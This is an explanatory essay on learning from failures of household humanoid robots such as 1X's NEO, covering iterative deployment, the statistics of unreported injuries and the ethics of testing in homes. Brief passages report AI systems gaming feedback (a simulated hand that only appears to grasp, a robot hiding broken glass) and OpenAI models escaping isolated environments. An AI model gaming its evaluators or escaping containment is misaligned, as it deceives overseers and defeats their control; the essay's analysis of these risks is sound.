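# Learning from the failures of AI robots in private homes

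## Robots in private homes and the practice of improving products through use

A home robot is a machine that does physical work in a private household, such as vacuuming a floor, mowing a lawn or cleaning a pool. Companies have sold single-purpose home robots for more than twenty years. Some now also take orders for a general-purpose humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body that is meant to eventually do most household chores. Such a humanoid is an *embodied AI agent*, meaning that a learned AI model chooses its actions and it moves or handles physical things. Its makers do not expect it to work well at first, and they plan to correct the failures they observe after release.

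Suppose a robot of this kind is putting away dishes while a two-year-old plays on the kitchen floor. A glass slips from its hand and lands unbroken on a rug a metre from the child, and the robot picks it up and carries on. On bare tiles, the same slip would have left shards within the child's reach. A maker can correct only the failures it learns about, and it would learn of this one only if the robot transmitted a record that somebody looked at, or if a parent in the next room heard the thud and reported it.

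### Which robots are in homes in late 2026

Millions of robots now work in homes, and nearly all of them are vacuum cleaners, mowers or pool cleaners. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) classify mowers and vacuum cleaners as limited systems and say that the humanoids that may one day tidy a home are prototypes.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but most go to places other than private homes. About 2,500 shipped worldwide in 2024, according to Rachman and his co-authors. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates 16,500 for the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 97% of them from Chinese vendors. *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the British news site Modern Robotics & A.I., reports this estimate and adds that most of the units went to factories, research laboratories and education. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, gives a similar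 figure for the quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far. It attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

Private buyers can already order small humanoids online, and the cheapest model from the Chinese maker Unitree starts at $4,900, so some households probably own one. Robots that their makers intend for housework are harder to buy. The trade article *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, October 2025) reported that the heads of Figure and Tesla both planned to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026. By late November 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. listed Figure's current robot as available only to business partners, and Tesla's Optimus as due to reach outside customers around the end of 2027.

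### NEO, the first humanoid on general sale for housework

1X Technologies, which began in Norway in 2014 and now has its headquarters in California, is the company furthest along with a household humanoid. It opened pre-orders for its robot NEO on 28 October 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives a price of $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. The robot weighs 30 kg, can carry 25 kg and can lift more than twice its own weight. It has a soft body and joints moved by motors that pull on tendons, a design 1X chose to make its movements gentle around people. The advertised chores include folding laundry, organizing shelves and tidying rooms, along with simpler jobs such as fetching things, opening the door to guests and turning off the lights.

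For a chore that NEO cannot yet do, the owner books a session with a "1X Expert", a *remote operator* who sees through the robot's cameras and controls or supervises it from elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the housework these operators would do. In May 2026, Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* noted that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. Reporters who tried the robot early on found that a person controlled most of its actions, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра.

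Reports conflict on how many NEOs have reached customers. According to that same article's headline, humanoids have finally arrived in apartments. *1X* (Segal, 2025), an investor's profile of the company, uses the phrase "initial consumer deployments", but it was last updated a month before pre-orders opened, so the phrase can hardly refer to buyers. The website Robots in Life puts the number shipped by early 2026 at about 20. If some robots had left the factory by then, they more likely went to staff than to customers, because according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, the robots then coming off the line went first to the company's internal team, for development and for testing in homes.

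In late August, 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026) reported that no NEO had yet reached a consumer. A month later, the technology writer 辰聪 (2026) reported in *机器人进家门？* that deliveries had slipped to the first quarter of 2027. The most recent source, Modern Robotics & A.I., still found "no confirmed customer delivery yet" on 30 November, so the best estimate of the number of paying households with a NEO is zero.

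1X took 10,000 orders for NEO in the first five days, but under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a pre-order buys a place on a waitlist, with no promise about when an invitation to purchase will come. Any claim today about how NEO behaves in customers' homes is therefore a forecast, and the evidence on household failures has to come from simpler robots, laboratories and trials.

### How a request becomes a movement

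NEO's movements come from a *vision-language-action model*, an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written request into robot movements. 1X calls its version Redwood. It has 160 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it small enough to run on a computer inside the robot. Take the request "put the glass in the cupboard". In outline, and following Segal's description of Redwood where it gives details, the process runs like this:

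1. Microphones pick up the request. A separate language model, which runs outside the robot, converts the speech into a structured instruction.
2. The cameras photograph the kitchen. Redwood receives the images and the instruction as long lists of numbers, together with other data such as the current position of the robot's joints.
3. From these numbers the model computes the next small movement of arms, hands, torso and legs together. The robot can therefore lean into a heavy door while it pushes.
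4. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. It repeats many times before the glass stands on the shelf.

In symbols, one turn of this cycle is *a* = π(*o*, *q*, *g*), where *o* is the images, *q* the joint positions, *g* the instruction, *a* the resulting movement and π the model. Engineers train π rather than write it by hand. In the basic method, imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a chore many times while a computer records *o*, *q*, *g* and the person's movement at every moment. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its movements come close to the recorded ones.

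π contains no line of code that forbids holding a wet glass loosely above a child. Makers can add separate safeguards, such as limits on force, but the robot learns the skill itself from examples. When the skill fails, there is usually no faulty line to repair, so engineers need recordings of that situation, or similar ones, to retrain the model.

In January 2026 1X introduced a different way to turn instructions into movement, which it calls a world model. According to 凤凰网, the model takes a written instruction, generates a video of what should happen next, and works out the movements that would produce it. 1X advertises that the robot can now generate and execute actions across "countless scenarios". But the predicted video can be wrong. Segal noted that the company's earlier world model sometimes lost track of objects and rendered physics imperfectly, and a robot that relies on a video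 with such errors may mishandle a real glass.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

辰聪 reports that robots from the Chinese company Galbot carry 23 kg crates on a Siemens circuit-board line in Nanjing, one every 120 seconds, and succeed more than 94% of the time. The crates are all the same size and arrive at the same spot. Even so, a 6% failure rate would mean nearly two failures an hour.

Homes lack this regularity. *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026), an analysis of 1X by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, gives several examples: cups, cupboard doors and shelves differ from one household to the next, a child may run up or a pet may block the way, and clothing changes shape with every touch. A home also changes from day to day. Wang Qian, who founded a Chinese robotics company, described an ordinary morning to 辰聪, with slippers kicked out of sight, unwashed bowls in the kitchen, a schoolbag on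 the floor and a glass of water knocked over by the cat. At the first household contest of the World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, some robots scratched the casings of wardrobes and washing machines, and some pulled off door handles.

Housework also takes so many movements that even a robot with a respectable success rate will make many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would need to act as intended 99.99% of the time. If a chore takes 50 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Most such mistakes are trivial and the robot can try again. But even if only one in a thousand could hurt somebody, each home would have one dangerous mistake every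 ten days on average.

### Iterative deployment and the vocabulary of failure

No laboratory can reproduce every kitchen, so makers want their robots in real ones. *Iterative deployment* means releasing a system in stages, learning from its failures in use, and correcting it before wider release. At 1X, for example, staff and some early test users tried a prototype called NEO Beta in 2024, and a version with changes based on their feedback followed in February 2025. The company then planned to place that version in "a few hundred to a few thousand" homes by the end of the year, according to Humanoid Guide's *1X to Test Humanoid Robots in Hundreds of Homes by 2025*. In April 2026, 1X still described its home testing as an internal programme for employees, with customers to follow.

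Buyers will help improve the robot whether or not they think of themselves as testers. Each session with a remote operator gets a chore done and produces a recording the model can learn from. Компьютерра compares this with Tesla, which for years gathered data from its customers' cars to train its driving software. In 华尔街见闻's view, NEO will succeed commercially only if the need for human help falls fast. There are serious arguments for and against the idea that this method can also make a robot safe.

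The answer depends on what goes wrong and who hears of it, so some terms need defining. A *failure* is any departure from what the robot should have done, whether or not harm follows, such as folding a damp towel and putting it in the wardrobe. A *hazardous failure* is one that could injure a person or animal or damage the home, such as setting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. A *near miss* is a hazardous failure that happens to cause no harm, as when the glass landed on the rug. An *incident report* is a record of a failure that reaches the maker, a regulator or the public. The parent's e-mail to 1X about the glass would be one. An *over-the-air update* is a software change that the maker sends to the robot over the internet, without a visit or a return. For example, every NEO might receive a version overnight that grips wet glasses more firmly.

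Robot makers have reason to want records of failures as much as successes. Li Xiang, who is responsible for training models at 恩戈罗 (Engeluo), a Chinese start-up that plans to put its first 2,000 robots into homes in 2027, complains to 辰聪 that today's training data contain only successes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, also needs failures. Segal writes that 1X does train Redwood on failed demonstrations. But failures in private homes, such as a glass ending up on the rug, are harder to collect than demonstrations that fail in front of an engineer.

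### Who sees a failure

Homes differ from other places where robots work in being *unmonitored*, meaning that no regulator, employer or bystander is present when the robot fails. The maker may still receive data, though what remote operators see and store is a separate question. Members of the household may be present, but they are not trained to spot hazards or paid to keep records.

| | Factory | Public road | Private home |
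|---|---|---|---|
| Who is nearby | Workers and supervisors | Other drivers, pedestrians, sometimes police | The household and its guests, or nobody |
| Who has a professional reason to look into it | The employer | Police and insurers, after a crash | Only the maker |
| What a harmless failure leaves behind | A stopped line or a missing part | Witnesses, perhaps another car's camera footage | The robot's own data, if it keeps any |
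| Who can learn of it without the maker | The employer | Anyone who was there | The household, if somebody noticed |

When a robot fails in a factory or on a road, the failure usually has a witness who neither made the robot nor bought it, although employers can keep accidents quiet and most near misses between cars go unrecorded. If one of the Nanjing robots drops a crate, the next station on the line is missing its parts within minutes. In a home, outsiders can learn of a failure only from the household or the maker. The family may not notice it, or may not think a dropped glass is worth reporting, and a company selling robots has an interest in limiting what it discloses.

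Often no one in the household will be home. Jang and colleagues present it as an advantage that owners can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. 1X's pre-order terms also restrict NEO to personal, domestic use, so buyers may use it only where there are no outside observers. During a session with a remote operator, at least one person is watching, if only through the robot's cameras. Those sessions should become rarer as the robot improves, and a larger share of the remaining failures will then happen with no human witness.

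## The theory of learning from failures that may go unseen

The best-known argument that iterative deployment makes AI safer comes from OpenAI. The company developed it for language models, which run on computers it controls. A robot's maker may never hear about a failure in a private home, so only parts of the argument apply to home robots.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. The company learned more about safety from real use than it could have from research alone, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but many of the hundreds of people it later stopped were misusing the model for other purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had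 also capped the length of the model's texts because earlier propagandists wrote long ones, but a trial showed that the caps had little effect on violations.

In early 2025, OpenAI turned this experience into a general principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI improves gradually, each system resembles the one before, and developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. As an exception, OpenAI may restrict a riskier model to trusted users or constrained settings.

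Gradual improvement is a fair assumption for many household robots, because next year's model will probably have a similar body and do similar chores. Families can adapt too, but only to failures they know about. For example, they can keep a toddler out of the kitchen while the robot handles glass.

OpenAI has since attached conditions to the principle. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) concerns a model that works alone for long periods. When a limited group of staff used the model, they saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. It concluded that no set of tests can foresee everything, so a developer must also watch a model closely once people use it, and be ready to step in, suspend it or return to an earlier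 version. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added the longer-term goal of producing *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, used in other safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the latest version of the policy, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even if no one was harmed. It also looks for incidents itself, without waiting for employees to report them.

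A robot maker could copy the release reviews fairly easily. 1X already plans to use NEO in employees' homes before customers', and it could use a review to decide when that step is safe. Close monitoring is much harder to copy, because OpenAI can watch its models on its own computers, while a robot maker would have to watch people at home.

### Objections to releasing first and correcting later

*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collects several critics' responses to OpenAI's 2025 statement. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2022 article, objected that the statement presented the caution of GPT-2's 2019 release as the product of an outdated theory. He replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment. In his view, the new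 account shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company stopped shipping. That burden would be especially hard to meet for home robots, because the evidence would have to come from homes where nobody is keeping records.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. But 1X's switch to a world model was a large change, so failures collected under the older method may be a poor guide to the new one.

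Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argued that with gradual rollouts, the public may encounter harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. This is almost inevitable with home robots, because some household has to be the first in which a robot drops a glass near a child. Whether that household agreed to the risk is a separate ethical question.

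In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers also use it to find out when to stop. He added that a company can release more boldly if it keeps control of the system, because it then has better options when something goes wrong. Over-the-air updates give a robot's maker some of this control. The maker can restore last month's software overnight, but it cannot replace a weak finger joint that way.

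### Wentworth's argument about hidden problems

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic difficulty in the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In iterative design, engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that companies do this without any special effort, because customers complain about the problems they see and engineers repair them. The remaining dangers are those that this process cannot handle, chiefly problems that nobody sees until after a disaster.

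Wentworth's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate an AI's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Raters can mark down only the faults they notice, so training removes visible faults and may even favour behaviour that merely looks good. If a maker trained its robots on owners' ratings, a robot that pushed broken glass under the fridge would score better than one that left it in the middle of the floor, even though a crawling child could still reach the shards. This could happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone.

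The essay is about AI powerful enough to endanger humanity, where one mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. But if a robot that puts away dishes injures someone, its maker can still learn from the failure and correct every other robot, though this does not help the person who was hurt.

Hidden problems, however, are just as much of an obstacle at small scale. Problems can also be partly hidden. An owner might see half of the glasses a robot drops but almost none of the times it leaves a gas tap slightly open. Finding and fixing only half of a robot's faults still makes it safer than fixing none. How well iterative deployment works therefore depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and what share of those failures people notice.

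### Is a robot like any other product?

The maker of an ordinary product, such as a kettle, develops it, tests it, and either sells it or sends it back for more work. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts thinks this loop is the wrong model for advanced AI. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives two main reasons and adds a point about who bears the consequences.

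An AI's behaviour in tests does not reliably predict its behaviour after release. In one example, engineers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The problem applies fully to home robots, whose movements also come from trained models. OpenAI and Korzekwa both start from the limits of testing. OpenAI concludes that developers need evidence from real use, while Korzekwa concludes that passing a test before release is not enough to show that a system is safe. The two conclusions are compatible if the first failures in use are mild enough to learn from, but only Korzekwa's helps if the first failure is a catastrophe.

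Korzekwa's other reason is that an advanced AI can do harm before it is released. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 a research model at OpenAI broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Today's household robots pose much less danger before release, because a prototype in the laboratory can injure an engineer but not a family.

Korzekwa argues that the harms of advanced AI would be widespread and fall almost entirely on outsiders. A home robot's harms are mostly local. They fall on the buyer, who has a reason to choose carefully, but also on children, guests and pets, who had no say in the purchase. Product safety is therefore a better model for a dishwashing robot than for the systems Korzekwa has in mind.

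Kettles in different homes usually fail separately, but robots of the same model share software and so can fail together. If an over-the-air update makes the robot misjudge the edge of a table, it does so in every home that installed the update, possibly on the same morning. The maker may receive many reports at once and react quickly, but by then many people have already been exposed to the fault.

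### From one failure to a safer robot

Five things have to happen before a failure in one home can make robots safer in all homes. The table applies them to the glass that landed on the rug. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. The percentages are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | What could go wrong | Assumed chance of success |
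|---|---|---|
| Somebody, or the robot's software, notices the failure | The parent is in another room and the robot registers nothing unusual | 50% |
| A report reaches the maker | The parent puts the glass away and forgets about it | 20% |
| Engineers find the cause | Without a recording, they cannot tell a wet glass from a weak grip | 50% |
| A correction reaches every home | Some robots are offline, or the fault lies in a worn part | 80% |
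| A check shows that the correction works | The new version grips more firmly and cracks thin glasses | 75% |

The chance of getting through all five steps is the product, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.03. Out of 100 different faults that each cause one failure, three would end in a working correction everywhere. The result is this low because the chances multiply, which is also why the weakest step offers the most room for improvement. If the maker delivered every correction perfectly, the result would rise only from 3% to 3.75%. If twice as many of the people who notice a failure reported it, the result would double to 6%.

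Repetition helps with the first two steps, noticing and reporting. In the table, the chance that a single failure is both noticed and reported is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the same fault occurs 50 times, independently, the chance that at least one occurrence is reported is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. Repetition helps less with the later steps. Fifty complaints about dropped glasses may help engineers trace the problem to a worn finger, but the finger still has to be repaired.

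OpenAI's handling of an incident on 20 September 2026 shows how fast the early steps can be in a monitored setting. An AI agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company found out without anyone being hurt or complaining, whereas in a home the same steps may depend on a tired parent deciding to write an e-mail.

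### How many reports a maker should expect

The first two steps can be combined into one number, the *reporting probability* *p*. It is the chance that a failure of a given kind leads to an incident report. Two other quantities matter. *Exposure*, *T*, is the total time that robots have been in use, counted in robot-hours, so ten robots working for three hours each make 30 robot-hours. The failure rate, λ, is the average number of failures of that kind per robot-hour. Then:

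expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability = *T* × λ × *p*

This is an average, and the actual number varies by luck. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of receiving no report at all is

P(no report) = e^(−*T*λ*p*)

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes, and each works two hours a day. Together they work 10,000 × 2 × 365 = 7.3 million hours a year. Suppose also that the robots cause one serious injury per million hours, and that one injury in ten leads to a report. On average, 7.3 people a year would be seriously hurt, and the maker would receive 0.73 reports. The chance that it would receive no reports all year is e^(−0.73), or 48%.

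In nearly half of such years, the maker would have no injuries on record even though about seven people were seriously injured. It could honestly tell customers that it knew of no injuries.

The steady-rate assumption makes the example slightly too optimistic. A faulty update might cause several injuries in one week and none for the rest of the year. For the same average number of injuries, such clustering makes a year without any report more likely than the formula gives.

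The maker can estimate only the product of λ and *p* from its reports. An average of 0.73 reports a year is equally consistent with 7.3 injuries a year, one in ten of them reported, and with 73 injuries a year, one in a hundred of them reported. To tell these cases apart, the maker needs an estimate of the reporting probability from a source other than its own report count.

### How safe is a robot with no reported injuries?

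Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a record with no bad events in it, the *rule of three*. If nothing has gone wrong in *T* hours, and somebody would have noticed if it had, then the rate is below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from the Poisson formula. Set the chance of seeing no events to 5%:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*T*

After a year with no injuries in the example fleet, and with perfect reporting, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 3 divided by 7.3 million hours, or 0.41 injuries per million hours. If the true rate were higher, a year with no injuries would occur less than 5% of the time.

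When only a share *p* of injuries leads to a report, *p* multiplies λ in the formula, and the bound becomes

λ ≈ 3/(*p* × *T*)

At *p* = 10% it is ten times higher, at 4.1 injuries per million hours, or as many as 30 serious injuries a year for this fleet. The table shows how the fleet would look at different reporting probabilities with the same true injury rate.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports in a year | Chance of no report all year | Upper bound after a year with no report, per million robot-hours |
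|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3 | 0.07% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 2.6% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 48% | 4.1 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 93% | 41 |

A year without injury reports would be strong evidence that the robot causes fewer than one injury per million hours if every injury were reported, but almost no evidence if only 1% were. With so few injuries reported, the maker should expect a year without reports even if the robot does injure someone once per million hours.

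The rule also exposes a weakness in releasing robots in small stages. Suppose the maker starts with 100 robots in the homes of employees, who report everything. If there are no injuries in the first year, over 73,000 robot-hours of exposure, the upper bound is about 41 injuries per million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots would cause about 300 injuries a year. Small trials limit the harm done during the trial and are good for finding common faults, but they provide very little information about rare injuries.

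To show that the robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the maker needs three million robot-hours without an injury if every injury is reported. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each running two hours a day, completes those hours in about 150 days. If only 10% of injuries are reported, the maker needs 30 million hours without a report, which takes the same fleet just over four years. If 1% are reported, it takes 41 years.

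### What software updates do to the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the robot stays the same, but under iterative deployment it is supposed to change. Nearly all of the old record still counts if an update only alters the robot's voice, but it is less clear how much does if engineers retrain the model that controls the arms. A learned model uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so training it to hold wet glasses more firmly may also change how it handles a knife. OpenAI made a related point about its own systems in a 2025 statement, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

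On a strict view, the evidence starts again from zero with each new version. If the maker updates the software every month, each version gets about 608,000 robot-hours. At 10% reporting, the expected number of injury reports per version is 0.06, and the chance of no report is 94%. After a month without reports, the upper bound is 49 injuries per million hours, about fifty times the rate assumed in the example. Perfect reporting would not solve this, because there would still be a 54% chance of no injury before the next version arrived.

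If only 10% of injuries are reported, the maker would need about 490,000 robots in use to show that a single monthly version causes fewer than one injury per million hours. It would already be replacing that version by the time it had the evidence.

Trager's advice to release often and change little therefore has a drawback. Small changes make it more reasonable to carry evidence over from one version to the next, but frequent releases leave less time to test whether that was justified. A maker could reduce this problem by updating safety-related parts, such as force limits, less often than the rest. It could also keep some robots on the old version for comparison, though the groups would have to be very large to compare rates of rare injuries.

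The same shortage of evidence makes it hard to check that a correction works, which is the last step in the chain. Suppose the maker learns of an injury, sends out a fix, and then hears of no further injury for a year. With the numbers in the example, the chance of a year without reports would be 48% if the fix did nothing and 69% if it halved the injury rate, so such a year is only weak evidence that the fix helped.

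A better check is to recreate the situation that led to the failure. OpenAI did this with its long-running model by adding new safeguards and then replaying some of the settings in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI noted that the replays were imperfect and that the model would not necessarily repeat the same actions. A robot maker can likewise set up a kitchen and have the robot carry wet glasses a thousand times, but only if someone has told the maker that wet glasses were the problem.

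### Which failures the loop can learn from

Rates and reporting probabilities differ greatly between kinds of failure. The next table gives assumed values for five kinds, again for a fleet of 10,000 robots.

| Kind of failure | Assumed rate per million robot-hours | Assumed reporting probability | Failures in a year | Reports in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up on a chore | 10,000 | 1% | 73,000 | 730 |
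| Breaks a glass | 1,000 | 5% | 7,300 | 365 |
| Near miss in an empty room | 100 | 0.1% | 730 | 0.73 |
| Serious injury | 1 | 10% | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| Fatal fire | 0.01 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The loop should work well for abandoned chores and broken glasses. Hardly anyone reports an abandoned chore, but robots abandon chores so often that the maker still receives about 61 reports on every monthly version. If an update makes the problem worse, engineers will know within weeks. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, where misuse was common enough for the company to notice unexpected patterns.

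In this example, near misses in an empty room are a hundred times as common as serious injuries but lead to just as few reports, because almost nobody sees them. They would be the most useful failures to learn from, since each shows a way the robot could hurt someone before it does. A robot that detected and reported them itself could make reports much more likely. If the probability of a report rose from 0.1% to 50%, the maker would receive 365 reports a year.

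Serious injuries are difficult to learn from both because they are rare and because a family may treat a burn or a cut without telling the maker that a robot was involved. Investigators and journalists would probably hear of every fatal fire, so the table uses a reporting rate of 100% for them, but this fleet would have one only about every 14 years. By then the maker would have replaced its software many times. Waiting for the first report is not an acceptable way to learn about an event this rare and severe, so the maker has to rely on analysis and on physical limits that work whatever the model does.

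On its own, then, the loop makes robots better at what owners readily see and complain about. A robot could finish more chores and break fewer glasses, and so become much more pleasant to live with, while seriously injuring people just as often. Owners and engineers could easily take these improvements as evidence that the robot had also become less likely to injure someone seriously.

### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

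People who notice a near miss may not learn from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in each version of the story, but the mission went smoothly, escaped failure by luck, or failed. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

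The space shuttle Columbia is a well-known case. Insulating foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to regard the strikes as a maintenance matter. In 2003, damage from a foam strike destroyed Columbia during its return to Earth and killed its crew of seven.

The later paper *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that did not happen tend to feel safer, while those who see a disaster that almost happened tend to become more careful. A parent who finds an unbroken glass on the rug might think only that nothing broke and leave the robot alone with the dishes again, or might think about the glass falling a metre from their child and write to the maker.

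Engineers face the same choice when they rank the incidents in a log. If they rank them by the damage caused, the glass on the rug will go at the bottom of the list, below a scratched wardrobe. OpenAI's rule of investigating failed safeguards whether or not harm followed is a sensible remedy. A robot maker could apply it by ranking each incident by the worst thing that could plausibly have happened, which for the glass on the rug would be a child cutting a hand.

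## The ethics of testing new machines in people's homes

Iterative deployment puts a robot in people's homes before anyone knows how often it will hurt someone. Even if the maker learns from every failure, a child who cuts a hand on broken glass gains little from the update that follows. Whether a maker may learn from failures in people's homes is therefore a moral question as well as a technical one.

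### The control dilemma

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. David Collingridge described this *control dilemma* in 1980. Today, a maker could still decide that its robots will never handle knives or work in a room with a small child, but it has little evidence on whether such rules are necessary. By 2040 it may have the evidence, but frail people may rely on robots to keep living at home, and a rule that bars robots from the kitchen could force some of these people to move.

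Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that predicting a new technology's effects better is enough, because even careful forecasts miss some effects and dramatic scenarios can distract from likelier ones. In the debate on nanotechnology, a story about tiny robots that multiply until they have consumed the planet drew attention away from more pressing concerns. A maker of home robots could likewise worry about a robot that attacks its owner and overlook one that leaves the gas on.

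The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch its effects and improve it in response. Van de Poel takes this idea from thinkers such as the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed through small experiments, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners usually know too little to do better than trial and error. This is much the same as iterative deployment, except that van de Poel adds moral conditions.

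### Sixteen conditions for a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. By the same standard, NEO is experimental, but a robot vacuum cleaner isn't. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society, even if the company doesn't call it one.

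The rules for experiments on people are therefore a natural starting point. Van de Poel grouped the rules from three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) under four principles from medical ethics, then adapted them into sixteen conditions for technology.

| Principle | What those who introduce the technology should do |
|---|---|
| Doing no harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; avoid undermining resilience |
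| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect for persons | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give participants influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Keep vulnerable people out, protect them specially or make sure they particularly benefit; spread risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

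Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. A maker that fails to meet one owes an explanation but has not necessarily acted wrongly. This leaves a lot to judgement, so two people could accept all sixteen conditions and still disagree about whether 1X should ship NEO next year.

Some philosophers reject the idea that new technology is a social experiment. Joost Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, cites critics who find the description irrelevant, or who think the word "experiment" loses its meaning if it covers so much. For home robots, the term matters little, because a maker ought to contain harm whether it is running an experiment or selling a product.

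### Applying the conditions to a home robot

A maker can contain harm by limiting what the robot can do, as well as by training it to be careful. NEO can lift more than 60 kg, but putting away plates takes a small fraction of that strength, so a cap on force would barely reduce its usefulness in the kitchen. A maker can also start with chores where failures do little harm, such as folding towels, and leave glasses, knives and hot pans for later. Van de Poel asks for containment only as far as is reasonably possible, so the maker need not prevent every bruise. But it should not use a family's kitchen to learn something it could have learned in a test kitchen.

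Anyone in the room should be able to halt the robot, and the maker should be able to halt every robot of that model. A humanoid also needs a safe way to stop, such as putting down a hot pan and then sitting down, because if its power is simply cut it may fall on somebody or freeze with the pan in its hand.

The maker must also be willing to stop the test, which is harder to guarantee. A company with 10,000 orders waiting has a strong incentive to treat an accident with an unclear cause as bad luck. It could commit itself in advance by publishing a list of failures that would lead it to suspend the whole fleet.

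Releasing robots in stages limits early harm, but a trial in a few hundred homes reveals little about rare injuries. Software updates should also be released in stages, because a faulty one can reach every home in one night. Employees make better-informed first testers than customers, but they may find it hard to refuse their employer's robot, and their children never agreed to work for the company.

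In any staged release, early owners bear more of the risk, while later owners get a safer robot and the maker keeps what it has learned. At $20,000, NEO at least places the early risk on people with enough money to refuse it. That could change if makers offered cheap robots in return for data. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) describes plans for a Dutch neighbourhood where residents could trade their data for lower rent. He expects cheap experimental housing to attract students and others with little money, who would also find it hardest to leave.

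### What consent can and cannot do

Informed consent is the usual safeguard in research on people, but van de Poel thinks it is too narrow for new technology. It may be impossible to find everyone a technology affects. Requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information a sensible person would want before consenting may also not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore relies on the four conditions under respect for persons, which include collective approval in place of individual consent.

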